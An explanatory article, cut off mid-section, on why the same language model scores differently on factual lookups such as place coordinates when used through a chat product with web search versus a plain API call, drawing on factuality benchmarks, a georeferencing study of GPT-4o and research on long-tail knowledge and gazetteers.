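# Web Search and API-Only Access: Why the Same Language Model Scores Differently on Factual Lookup

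## What is the difference between asking a chatbot and calling its model through an API?

A large language model is a trained network that produces text. Most people use one through a chat product such as ChatGPT, a website or app built around the model. Developers usually reach the same model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send it requests. The two routes can give different answers to the same factual question. This may be because the chat product searched the web, while a plain API request leaves the model with only what it learned in training. But API requests can include search too, and the two routes also differ in other ways.

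### The model and the product

A model consists of its weights, also called parameters, which are often many billions of numbers. Developers adjust these numbers during training until the model predicts the next piece of text well across a very large collection of writing. The numbers then stay fixed, and one saved set of them is called a checkpoint. A model can state many facts, even though its weights contain no table of facts that a person could read, because predicting sentences about Paris requires something like knowing where Paris is. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can state without looking anything up.

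A chatbot combines a model with other parts, such as hidden instructions, filters and web search. Under recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but doesn't become a system until someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The recital also lists APIs as one way to place a model on the market. Asking ChatGPT a question therefore tests a product, while sending the same question through an API without tools comes closer to testing the model.

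### One question by two routes

A factual lookup is a question with one short answer that anyone can check, such as "What are the coordinates of this village?", asked about a real, named village. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of factuality tests from Google, sets stricter criteria for its questions. Each must target a single fact with only one correct answer, and the wording must make the expected type of answer clear. The answer should be a name or a number, since a model can guess a yes or a no. The fact must not change over time, unless the question includes a date.

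Coordinates meet these criteria fairly well, but a settlement covers an area, so the grader has to choose a tolerance. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of an OpenAI test of short factual questions, includes a question on the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. The accepted answers run from 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees, a strip a little under five kilometres wide at that latitude.

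In a closed-book API call, the developer sends the question and the name of a model, and offers no tools. The network turns the question into probabilities for the next fragment of text, picks a fragment, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The training text probably contained the coordinates of Lilongwe many times, but it may have contained those of a small village only once or never. The network can produce a longitude to four decimal places in either case, and the number looks equally precise whether or not the network learned it in training. Nothing in the process checks the number against an outside source.

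To enable search in an API call, the developer adds a search tool to the request. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, gives an example about the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model first outputs a line announcing a search, then a search call with the query "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers run the search and add the results, here a Wikipedia page, to the model's context window, which is the text the model can use as it writes. The model then gives the date and place of birth and cites that page. The response also includes a count of searches, which is one in this example.

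For the village, the query might include its name, a region and the word "coordinates", and the results might include a gazetteer, a database of place names with their coordinates. The model then has to find the right number on a page and copy it, rather than recall it.

The loop can run more than once. According to Anthropic, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches. Cheng and colleagues, whose search test leans towards questions that need several steps, recorded averages of 3.2 to 4.7 searches per question across fifteen models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explains in its *Web search* guide that its reasoning models can also open a page and look for a passage inside it. The citations in the finished answer point only to the most relevant pages, so a developer who wants every address the model consulted has to request a separate list of sources.

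What a model learned in training still matters when search is on, because the model has to write the query. In their paper on *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out that a model must understand context and acronyms to search efficiently. A model that places a village in the wrong country may well search for the wrong village.

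### Absent, optional and forced search

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer web search through their APIs, so a model called this way may still be able to search. The settings determine whether search is off, optional or required.

OpenAI's two interfaces handle web search differently. In the newer one, the Responses API, web search is a tool. By default the model can use or skip it depending on the prompt, but developers can require a search with a setting. The older one, Chat Completions, supports web search only through specialised search models, which, OpenAI wrote in November 2026, "always search before responding". In October 2026 OpenAI advised developers to switch to the Responses API if they wanted the model to decide whether to search. Developers who switch may also change models, because the search model in Chat Completions, gpt-5-search-api, is not the one OpenAI recommends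 for new work in the Responses API.

Anthropic lets Claude decide whether to search the web. According to the company, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge such as established facts. Developers can use instructions to encourage or discourage searching, and can cap the number of searches.

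That rule is hard to apply to village coordinates. They hardly ever change, so they look like established facts that need no search, but those of an obscure village may be missing from the training data, in which case the model should search. To choose well, the model would need some signal of whether the coordinates it remembers are reliable. This depends on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Jackson and colleagues warn that poorly calibrated models may call tools unnecessarily and ignore them when needed.

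Google's Gemini models now work similarly. The developer enables the search tool, and the model determines whether a search could improve the answer. In late 2024, Google instead ran a search for every request with the tool switched on, unless the developer chose a "dynamic" mode with a threshold from 0 (always search) to 1 (never search). "Gemini with search" may therefore refer to forced search in an older paper and optional search in a recent one.

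"Search-enabled" should mean only that the model was allowed to search, because it may still have answered from its weights. A search can also fail, in which case Anthropic's API still reports the request as a success and puts the error in the body of the response. An evaluator who doesn't read the log could count a closed-book answer as a searched one.

Chat products have the same range of settings, though users see less of it. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the product may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, or the user can select Search manually. ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more queries and sends them to an outside search provider. It may also use the user's approximate location and saved memories, so two people who type the same question can trigger different searches.

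### Four combinations

Access route and search are separate choices, and together they give four set-ups.

| | Search on | Search off |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat product** | The product searches automatically, or the user selects Search | An administrator has disabled web search for the workspace |
| **API** | The request includes a search tool, or goes to a model that always searches | The request includes no tools |

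Some organisations use chat without search. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, administrators at a firm or university can switch web search off. ChatGPT then does not search even if a user asks it to.

People who compare a chatbot with "the API" often compare the top-left cell with the bottom-right one, and so change two things at once. Suppose the chatbot places the village correctly and the plain API call misses by 200 kilometres. Search may well explain the miss. But the chat product may also have run a different checkpoint, or given the model instructions that the API call lacked. Writing A for the share of questions answered correctly, the gap splits like this:

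A(chat, search on) − A(API, search off) = [A(API, search on) − A(API, search off)] + [A(chat, search on) − A(API, search on)]

The first bracket is the effect of search within the API, and the second is the effect of the access route with search on. Measuring only the two set-ups on the left gives the sum of these effects, but not the size of each. You could equally split the gap using chat without search as the intermediate set-up. The two splits agree only if search helps as much on one route as on the other, and I see no reason to assume that it does.

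Even a comparison along one row of the table may not isolate the effect of search. When OpenAI launched search in ChatGPT in 2024, the feature ran on a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o (InfoQ, 2024), so a user who turned search on could also be changing the model. OpenAI's specialised search models raise the same problem in the API today. A cleaner test is to send the same questions to one named checkpoint through one interface, with and without the search tool.

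### Right, wrong and declined

Graders have marked replies to factual lookups as right, wrong or declined since the original SimpleQA in 2024, and *Cortex* (2026) still uses this scheme. Haas and colleagues count a reply as wrong if it hedges but commits to a false answer. They count it as declined if it lists several candidates without choosing one, or if it is too vague to confirm or contradict the reference answer. Their examples of declining include a reply that the model cannot answer without researching the web, which is sensible for a closed-book model asked about an obscure village. Jackson and colleagues add a fourth grade, partly correct, for answers at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 where the reference answer is 24.8.

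Accuracy doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a declined one. In the closed-book results of Haas and colleagues, GPT-4o attempted 97% of the questions and answered 34.4% of all questions correctly and about 63% incorrectly. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5%, and answered 19.2% of all questions correctly and about 16% incorrectly. GPT-4o had much higher accuracy, but someone who plans to act on the answers might prefer Claude Opus 4 because it was wrong about a quarter as often.

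Both of those models are old by now, but the two qualities still come apart. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an updated edition of the firm's closed-book test, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the start of November 2026, at 68%. The lowest hallucination rate, 4%, belonged to a different model, Gemini 4 Argon. The firm defines that rate as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

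It measures the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

How often a model declines also depends on the instructions and the scoring. The prompt for this test, reprinted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tells the model to say so clearly if it does not know the answer or needs "more context or tools". Many other tests encourage guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that none of four widely used benchmarks gives any credit for declining, so a guess can never score worse than no answer. The same checkpoint, with the same knowledge, could plausibly decline often when the prompt includes an instruction like this test's and rarely when it doesn't.

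Search can improve a score by replacing wrong answers or declined ones with correct ones, and accuracy alone doesn't show which happened. The FACTS results give the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers with and without search, but Cheng and colleagues used different questions for the two tests. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the closed-book questions and 22.5% of those in the search test, a drop that combines the effect of search with the effect of the questions.

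## How large was the gap when the same model was asked to locate named places?

Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones (2025), in *Large Multi-Modal Model Cartographic Map Comprehension for Textual Locality Georeferencing*, gave the same place descriptions to OpenAI's GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which could search the web, and through the API, which could not. With only the description, ChatGPT was off by an average of 10.91 km and the API by 155.82 km. The API's mean error was about fourteen times as large, but one or two badly misplaced records could account for most of the difference, and the experiment can't show how much of it came from search.

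### Twenty-five herbarium records

The study is mainly about georeferencing, which means turning a written description of a place into coordinates. Natural history collections hold an estimated three billion specimens, and for millions of those collected before GPS, a line of text may be the only detailed record of where they came from. One New Zealand label places a wildlife reserve on the "NE shore of L. Wairarapa - about 400m from lake". To georeference it, a person or a model has to identify the lake, find its coordinates, and then pick a point 400 metres from the right stretch of shore. This is harder than a pure factual lookup. Search can help with the first two steps, but it probably does little for the last.

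The researchers took plant records that a New Zealand herbarium had supplied to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), a public database of specimen records. They kept only descriptions of at least 60 characters, because shorter ones often contain little more than a place name, and drew 25 at random. They treated GBIF's coordinates as the correct answers. An earlier study they cite found accurate coordinates in 83% of GBIF's georeferenced records, so perhaps four of the 25 reference points are wrong, but both routes were scored against the same points.

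The researchers told GPT-4o that it was an expert in language and geography and asked for coordinates in decimal degrees. A longer version of the prompt also included the region and the country. They entered the prompts into ChatGPT by hand and sent the same wording through the API. For comparison, they ran GEOLocate, a program that museums have used for about twenty years to convert place descriptions into coordinates.

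They also tested their own method. They drew a map around the places in each description, laid a labelled grid over it, and asked GPT-4o, through the API, which cell contained the collection site. The table gives each method's mean error, and the share and number of the 25 records it placed within 1, 3 and 10 km.

| Method | Mean error | Within 1 km | Within 3 km | Within 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
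| ChatGPT, description only | 10.91 km | 8% (2) | 16% (4) | 64% (16) |
| API, description only | 155.82 km | 4% (1) | 16% (4) | 40% (10) |
| ChatGPT, region and country added | 10.12 km | 8% (2) | 16% (4) | 68% (17) |
| API, region and country added | 39.98 km | 0% (0) | 12% (3) | 56% (14) |
| GEOLocate, with or without region | 107.23 km | 16% (4) | 28% (7) | 52% (13) |
| Gridded map, measured between cell centres | 1.03 km | 60% (15) | 96% (24) | 100% (25) |

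The map method's results look far better than the rest, but the method had a lot of human help. The researchers marked the place names by hand and checked that every map contained the true location, so even a poor choice of cell could not be very far off. They also zoomed in by hand where a long river or road would have made the map too coarse. The result shows that GPT-4o could do well through the API once someone else had found the right area, but not how well it could have found that area itself.

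### What the averages hide

A mean over 25 records is very sensitive to a single bad answer. Multiplying the difference between the two means by the number of records gives the total distance behind the gap:

25 × (155.82 − 10.91) ≈ 3,623 km

A single record could therefore produce the whole gap if GPT-4o placed it about 3,600 km further off through the API than in ChatGPT and the two routes did equally well, on average, on the other 24. Two records misplaced in eastern Australia, each about 2,000 km from the right spot, would have much the same effect. The paper doesn't list the error for each record, so readers can't tell whether either happened.

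With the description alone, the API's errors in the table add up to about 3,896 km. The ten records within 10 km account for at most 70 km of this, so the other fifteen were off by an average of at least 255 km. ChatGPT's errors add up to only 273 km. Nine of its answers were more than 10 km off, but they were off by at most 26 km on average, and none can have been off by more than about 155 km. The API therefore made at least one error much larger than any of ChatGPT's. It can't have placed a record in Britain or North America, though, because an error that large would exceed its total.

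Some of the descriptions could lead to large errors. One refers to cliffs between Mount Azimuth and Courrejolles Point, which are on Campbell Island, more than 600 km south of New Zealand's South Island. Placing the cliffs on the South Island would add at least 24 km to a model's mean error.

Counting the records within a given distance reduces the influence of such mistakes. Within 3 km, the two routes tie at four records each. Within 10 km, ChatGPT leads by 16 to 10. That lead is still substantial, and a single outlier can't explain a difference of six records, but it suggests a smaller gap than the fourteenfold difference in error does.

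Whether GEOLocate did better than ChatGPT also depends on the measure. Its mean error was about ten times as large, but it placed more records within 1 km and within 3 km. It was apparently more precise when it found the right place, but its errors were much larger when it didn't.

A few very large errors seem to be common in this kind of test. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025), which tested models on 43 historical land grants, most errors were under 40 km, but a handful were much larger. In *Using large language models to address the bottleneck of georeferencing*, Xie, Park and colleagues dropped the worst 5% of each method's results. After this exclusion, GPT-4o, called through the API with the country, state and county in the prompt, had a median error of 9.7 km on plant specimens from around the world. The exclusion is a reasonable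 way to describe typical performance over their 5,000 records. With 25 records, the same rule would drop about one from each method, and for the API that might be the record that produced most of the gap.

### Naming the region

Adding the region and country to the prompt reduced the API's mean error from 155.82 to 39.98 km, but ChatGPT's only from 10.91 to 10.12 km. The gap between them shrank from about 145 km to about 30 km.

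Since the region narrows down where to look, this suggests that much of the original gap came from choosing the wrong place, as many of New Zealand's rivers, hills and settlements share their names with others at home and abroad. The rest of the table fits this reading, because the hint helped the model find the right area but not the exact spot. With the region named, the API placed 14 records within 10 km, up from 10, but three within 3 km, down from four.

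Like the gap, the 79% figure is based on means, so correcting one very bad answer could produce most of it. In the number of records within 10 km, ChatGPT's lead fell by half with the hint, from six to three.

A larger test involving two of the same researchers supports the idea that the hint mainly prevents very large mistakes. In *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models*, Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2025) sent 500 New Zealand descriptions through the API to GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models. They tried several prompts, including one with only the description and one that also named the region and country.

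| Model | Prompt | Mean error | Median error | Within 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Description only | 476 km | 9.12 km | 52% |
| GPT-4o | Region added | 45.33 km | 8.69 km | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Description only | 399.14 km | 11.72 km | 45.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Region added | 51.18 km | 9.9 km | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | Description only | 333 km | 13.26 km | 43.57% |
| GPT-5 | Region added | 50.94 km | 7.81 km | 57.4% |

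Naming the region cut GPT-4o's mean error by 90% but its median error by only 5%. The hint barely changed the error for most of the 500 records but greatly reduced it for a few. Britain is roughly 18,500 km from New Zealand, so confusing the two in a dozen records would be enough to explain the whole drop in the mean.

This also shows how much the mean in the 25-record study depended on luck. If a dozen of the 500 records had gone that far astray, a random draw of 25 would miss all of them about 54% of the time. Two research teams could follow the same procedure and report mean errors for the API that differ by hundreds of kilometres, just because one of them happened to draw such a record. (The two samples are not quite alike, as the larger one also includes short descriptions.)

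ChatGPT may also have needed the hint less because its search can use a person's location and saved memories. Two of the three researchers work in Auckland, and they also gave ChatGPT prompts that named New Zealand. ChatGPT could have identified the country from their location or a memory of those prompts before it found anything on the web. The paper has no evidence that this happened but doesn't rule it out, and the result would look much like an effect of search.

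### Close to the target

If ChatGPT used search, the search did little to improve its precision. ChatGPT placed only two of the 25 records within 1 km of the correct location, whether or not it was given the region. Wijegunarathna and colleagues suggest this is partly because the models worked with single points. A lake, mountain or reserve can extend for many kilometres, so one point doesn't show where, for example, a lake's north-east shore is. They also think the models made too little use of the spatial relations in the descriptions.

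The larger test supports the same conclusion. Fernando and colleagues deleted the distance from 59 descriptions that contained an explicit one, such as "30 miles S of Auckland City". GPT-4o then became more accurate, so it was evidently not making good use of the numbers. Xie and colleagues similarly found that each additional distance word in a description was associated with a somewhat larger error for GPT-4o. Looking up Auckland's coordinates would not fix this, because the model would still have to measure 30 miles south from there.

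GBIF's records are public, so a model that can search could in principle find the specimen's own entry and copy its coordinates, which would give an error of almost zero. Only two of ChatGPT's answers to either prompt were within 1 km, so it can't have done this more than twice in a run.

### Was search the cause?

The researchers attribute the difference to the API version's inability to browse, which they say "significantly hinders the quality of georeferencing". Besides the numbers, they point to the reasoning the model gave with some answers. They report that the versions with internet access could produce accurate coordinates for the places named in the descriptions.

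I think the study makes search a likely cause of the gap, because good coordinates for the named places should prevent the kind of large mistake seen with the API. The results also fit this explanation, since ChatGPT was much better than the API at finding the right area but no better at placing records within 3 km. I don't think the study shows how large the effect of search was.

The biggest problem is that the researchers did not test the API with search, so the gap combines the effect of search with the effect of the access route.

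The paper describes ChatGPT as able to search, but it also doesn't report how often ChatGPT searched or which pages it used. The model's account of its reasoning is weaker evidence than a log. When Fernando and colleagues tried out prompts in ChatGPT with the older GPT-4, the responses described calculating the answers from the approximate locations of the named places. Such an explanation can read much the same whether the coordinates came from a web page or from the model's weights.

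The study reports one set of answers for each condition, but a model can give different coordinates when asked again. OSGeo's *Georeferencing Natural History Collections at Scale* (2026), a conference abstract about work at the Smithsonian's natural history museum, describes coordinates from several leading models as highly variable and impossible to reproduce. If a description could refer to two places, GPT-4o might pick the right one in one run and the wrong one in the next. Because a single record can move the mean by more than 100 km, one run is not enough to tell a lasting difference from an unlucky answer.

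The two routes may well have used different checkpoints of GPT-4o. The paper gives GPT-4o as the model for both, but it names an exact version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, only for the map method, and ChatGPT's search began on a fine-tuned GPT-4o. A different checkpoint could affect how well the model recalls places, how it interprets a description, or how readily it guesses.

### Has anyone repeated it?

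No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with one model, the same descriptions, and search on one side only. Fernando and colleagues come closest, but they tested their 500 records only through the API. They used ChatGPT to develop their prompts, with errors of about 3 km on one sample description, but that was with GPT-4, and the main test used later models. They confirm that GPT-4o without search makes some huge errors on New Zealand descriptions, and that naming the region prevents most of this error.

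Their results also suggest that the problem persisted after GPT-4o, at least for a while. GPT-5 had a mean error of 333 km with the description alone and 159 km when the prompt asked it to think step by step. With the region named, this fell to 51 km. Fine-tuning is a possible alternative to search. The team fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, on about 20,000 New Zealand records, and it placed 71% of the sample within 10 km, more than any of the OpenAI models.

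In *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026), a language model located 365 place names, and only two of its estimates were more than 161 km (100 miles) off. This suggests that very large errors can be rare in some set-ups, but the task was different and the study did not compare a chat product with an API.

Products built on closely related models can differ at finding locations even when both can search the web, so search may not explain every difference between products. According to an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), Google's AI Mode was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research at working out where photographs were taken. Both products search the web, and AI Mode also runs on a version of Gemini 2.5. However, this test used photographs rather than herbarium labels.

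The 2025 figures are therefore best treated as a result about GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. A newer model might remember more places or search more reliably, so the gap could be smaller or larger. The ChatGPT part of the comparison would also be difficult to repeat exactly, because OpenAI decides which models people can select. According to the same article, the company withdrew older models when it released GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after complaints.

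The difference between chat and API access still matters in practice. *Use Case*, a lesson on georeferencing museum specimens, teaches the method in a chat interface because it is more familiar, but notes that a real project would use an API. A curator who tries a few labels in a chatbot, likes the results and then sends thousands more through an API without search may get much worse coordinates. Museum records often supply the country and region, and including them in every prompt would be an easy precaution.

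## Why do questions about named places depend on retrieval?

A language model learns facts largely through repetition, and most named places appear too rarely in its training text for it to learn their exact locations. Naming the region in the prompt prevented most of GPT-4o's huge errors in New Zealand, but this gives the model only the rough area. To give the exact location, the model must either remember the place or look it up. Looking it up usually helps, but finding the wrong place can make the answer less accurate than it would have been without a lookup.

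### Recall depends on repetition

A single sentence giving a village's coordinates changes a model's weights very little during training, while thousands of sentences about Paris repeatedly shift them in the same direction. Researchers use the term "long tail" for the huge number of facts that each appear rarely.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy on a question varies with the number of relevant training documents. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

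The counts are rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. In a check of one matched document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer. Even so, accuracy depended on the two names appearing together. Among questions whose pair appeared in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning just one of the two didn't predict accuracy. A village could therefore appear in hundreds of news stories without the model learning its coordinates, since news stories rarely print them.

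People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions about rare facts, so those questions don't seem to be inherently harder. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents that matched a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few matching documents to begin with. This suggests that repetition causes better recall and isn't just correlated with it.

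Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result with a different method in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They generated 14,000 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

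Kandpal and colleagues were more positive about size. In their tests, accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with each multiplication of the parameter count, but so slowly that a model would need between a quadrillion and a quintillion parameters to match people (the paper gives both figures).

### Facts seen once or never

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that language models would make some errors even if their training text contained no mistakes. Its main example is birthdays. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model can know only the birthdays it has seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

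It may seem odd that facts seen once should matter so much, since a model could memorise them. The argument relies on an estimator devised by Alan Turing: the share of items that turn up once in a sample indicates how often the next item will be one that never turned up at all. Many facts seen once are thus a sign of many more that the model never saw, and it can only guess at those. The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

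error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model is, and is usually small after the first stage of training. With a billion examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, the two middle terms are each about half a percentage point. If s is 20%, the minimum error rate is then about 19% minus δ.

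Coordinates have far more possible wrong answers than birthdays. A grid of cells 0.01 degrees on a side divides New Zealand into roughly 290,000 cells, while a year has 365 days. However, the theorem assumes that answers follow no pattern, and coordinates partly do. A village lies inside its district, so a model that has learned the district's location can get the first digits right, and the argument applies best to the remaining digits.

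It also applies only to base models, which have not yet been trained further to act as assistants. Kalai and colleagues stress that a model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". That would help someone who might otherwise trust a made-up longitude, but they would still have no coordinates.

### Have larger models closed the gap?

Larger models recall many more obscure facts than the models of 2022 did, but they are still less accurate on rare facts than on common ones. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models, without search, on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The best models answered nearly every question correctly at the easiest levels, and GPT-5.5 averaged 82.6% across all seven. At the hardest level, the leading models scored about 22–28%, and Li thinks some of those correct answers were lucky guesses.

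Li sorted the questions by which models could answer them and used a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to set the last boundary, so the hardest level was bound to look hard. This affects his comparison across model sizes less. Among open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li's explanation is that a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store an arbitrary fact.

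Thinking for longer should therefore help little when the model never learned the fact. Li found that reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, with the largest gains at medium difficulty and none at the hardest level. *GeoBenchLLM* (2026), a set of geographic tests that includes coordinate prediction, found that reasoning could help small models catch up with larger ones, especially on tasks that involve reasoning or applying knowledge.

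Other recent tests mostly agree. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which scored the accuracy of longer answers, GPT-5 got 0.74–0.88 on popular subjects and 0.50–0.63 on rare ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that the effect of popularity depended on the model. Llama 4 Scout produced only 6–8% of the expected facts at every level of popularity, though its score was so low that it had little room to fall on rarer subjects.

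The clearest evidence on places comes from *GPSBench* (2026), which tested 14 models on matching coordinates to places. Questions usually start with a place's name instead, but the test shows how detailed a model's knowledge of geography is.

| Model | Right country | Right province | Right city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 72.9% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.4% | 61.7% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.1% | 61.2% | 12.9% |
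| GPT-5 nano | 71.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

Small random changes to the coordinates made little difference, which suggests that the models had learned some geography and not just memorised strings of digits. But their knowledge was coarse. GPT-5.1 also did slightly worse than the older GPT-4.1 in all three columns, so a newer model isn't always better at geography. All four models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

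*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well three open models could describe specific locations in Los Angeles and London. Two gave descriptions that were worse than ones picked at random. After further training on the same locations, all three improved substantially. So a model's weights can store this kind of detail, but these models hadn't learned it from ordinary training.

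### Names, boundaries and change

A birthday question usually identifies one person, but a place name often fits several places. Li's example is Putnam, which is useless in a question that doesn't also name the state. When he audited his harder questions from Wikidata, about 12% had this kind of defect. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (Horde-Vo, Duckham and He, 2026) found that around 17% of its list of about 51,000 places was ambiguous.

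A model answering without search is more likely to confuse two places with the same name when its training data mentions one far more often. Most text about "Sydney" refers to the Australian city, so the model may give facts about that city when asked about Sydney, Nova Scotia.

A place can also have several names. The German city of Chemnitz was called Karl-Marx-Stadt from 1953 to 1990, and documents from that period help a model locate Chemnitz only if it has learned that both names refer to the same city. Old spellings, translations and local nicknames split the mentions further. If a small village is rarely mentioned, each version of its name may appear only once or twice.

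Many places have no single correct point. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025), which asked models for the coordinates of St Anne's Column in Innsbruck, chose a monument to avoid unclear boundaries. Rivers are much harder. The Waikato, New Zealand's longest river, leaves Lake Taupō about 190 km in a straight line from its mouth. One database might list the mouth and another a point halfway along. A model could give either and be marked wrong, so retrieval helps only if the source and the grader use the same convention.

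Even a place's coordinates can go out of date. Sweden has been moving the centre of Kiruna about three kilometres east because an iron mine is undermining the old one, and most text about the town describes the old site. Details such as a place's official name or district change more often, and a model or search tool uses them to tell the place from others with the same name.

### How many digits are enough?

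One degree of latitude is about 111 km. If someone rounds a latitude to the nearest 0.1 degree, the result can be off by up to half of that step:

0.05 × 111 km ≈ 5.6 km

| Decimal places in the latitude | Largest error from rounding |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56 km |
| 1 | 5.6 km |
| 2 | 560 m |
| 3 | 56 m |
| 4 | 5.6 m |
| 6 | 6 cm |

A degree of longitude is also about 111 km at the equator, but it shrinks towards the poles, to about 84 km at 41 degrees south, near Wellington. Rounding both coordinates to one decimal place there can move a point by almost 7 km. A model could therefore give coordinates that are correct to one decimal place and still fail a test that requires an answer within 5 km.

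More decimals don't make an answer more accurate, though. The St Anne's Column test asked for six decimal places, which implies a precision of a few centimetres. Its reference latitude, 47.265556 degrees north, is exactly 47 degrees, 15 minutes and 56 seconds, so someone probably converted it from whole seconds. A second of latitude is about 31 metres, so the last few decimals mean very little. GPT-4o's answers varied randomly over 100 repetitions and were also consistently offset.

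Graders often give no partial credit for numbers. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the SimpleQA Verified question from earlier, an answer of 33.8 is inside the accepted range by about 240 metres, while 33.9 is outside it by more than 10 km. An answer on the wrong continent would get the same mark as 33.9. Scoring by distance is fairer, but a small slip in writing a coordinate can still have a large effect. Leaving the minus sign off Wellington's latitude moves the city more than 9,000 km, into the North Pacific.

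These digits are also hard to guess. Mallen and colleagues found that models often did well on questions about which country something was in, even for obscure subjects, because the name gave a clue. A model might infer from the name "Te Awamutu" that a town is in New Zealand, but the name doesn't help much with the second decimal place.

### What a gazetteer adds

A gazetteer typically lists each place's name, coordinates, type and the larger area it belongs to. The record for a hamlet can be as exact as the record for a capital, even if people rarely write about the hamlet. A search returns several records when places share a name, and can return none when the place isn't in the gazetteer. A model answering from its weights may give one confident answer in both cases.

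How often text mentions two places together is also a poor guide to how close they are. Horde-Vo and colleagues point out that people mention Sydney together with Melbourne, hundreds of kilometres away, more often than with Canada Bay, a part of Sydney. A model trained on such text learns which places people discuss together, whereas a gazetteer records which ones are close to each other.

In principle, a large model has room for a gazetteer's coordinates. GeoNames, one of the largest gazetteers, lists 25 million place names. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so assigning a place to the right square kilometre takes about 27 bits of information:

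25 million × 27 bits ≈ 675 million bits

Li cites estimates that models can store two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At two bits, the coordinates would take up about 340 million parameters, a tiny part of a trillion-parameter model. This figure assumes ideal training and leaves out the capacity needed to tell the names apart. Looking up a record is much simpler than training a model to recall it. A developer would have to show the model each record many times, which would take away from other training, and repeat some of that work when records changed.

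Horde-Vo and colleagues concluded that language models have not made gazetteers unnecessary. They tested five text encoders, small models that turn passages into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. Each encoder read a place name in context, mostly from news articles or Wikipedia, and had to find the matching entry among the gazetteer's 51,000 places. It either compared the passage with every entry at once or worked down the hierarchy from continent to country to province to city.

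Using the hierarchy made the encoders much better at finding the right country. On a set of news articles, the encoder BGE's accuracy rose from 26% to 84%. Results for exact locations were mixed. The encoder EmbeddingGemma placed 56% of the names in the same articles within 161 km of the correct location, up from 53%, but on a harder set from local newspapers that share fell from 47% to 36%. The researchers suggest that the encoders represented provinces and districts poorly, so a search that had to pass through those levels could go wrong.

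The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The encoders had at most 600 million parameters and were not chatbots, so the results are weak evidence of what a leading model remembers. Both methods also chose from a list taken from a gazetteer. The comparison therefore shows the value of the gazetteer's hierarchy, but not what would happen without a gazetteer.

Horde-Vo and colleagues note that gazetteers often leave out historical names, everyday local names and names in other languages. A model trained on old books and travel writing may recognise a name that the gazetteer lacks.

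### When a lookup makes the answer worse

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* shows what can happen when a gazetteer or map service doesn't fit the question. The study tested models on their own and also gave two of them access to Google's geocoder, which converts place names into coordinates. Those two could query it several times and average the results.

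| Model | Geocoder | Mean error | Median error | Within 10 km (of 43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 28.5 km | 25.4 km | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 37.2 km | 34.2 km | 7 |
| o4-mini | No | 41.6 km | 27.4 km | 3 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 37.6 km | 33.6 km | 6 |

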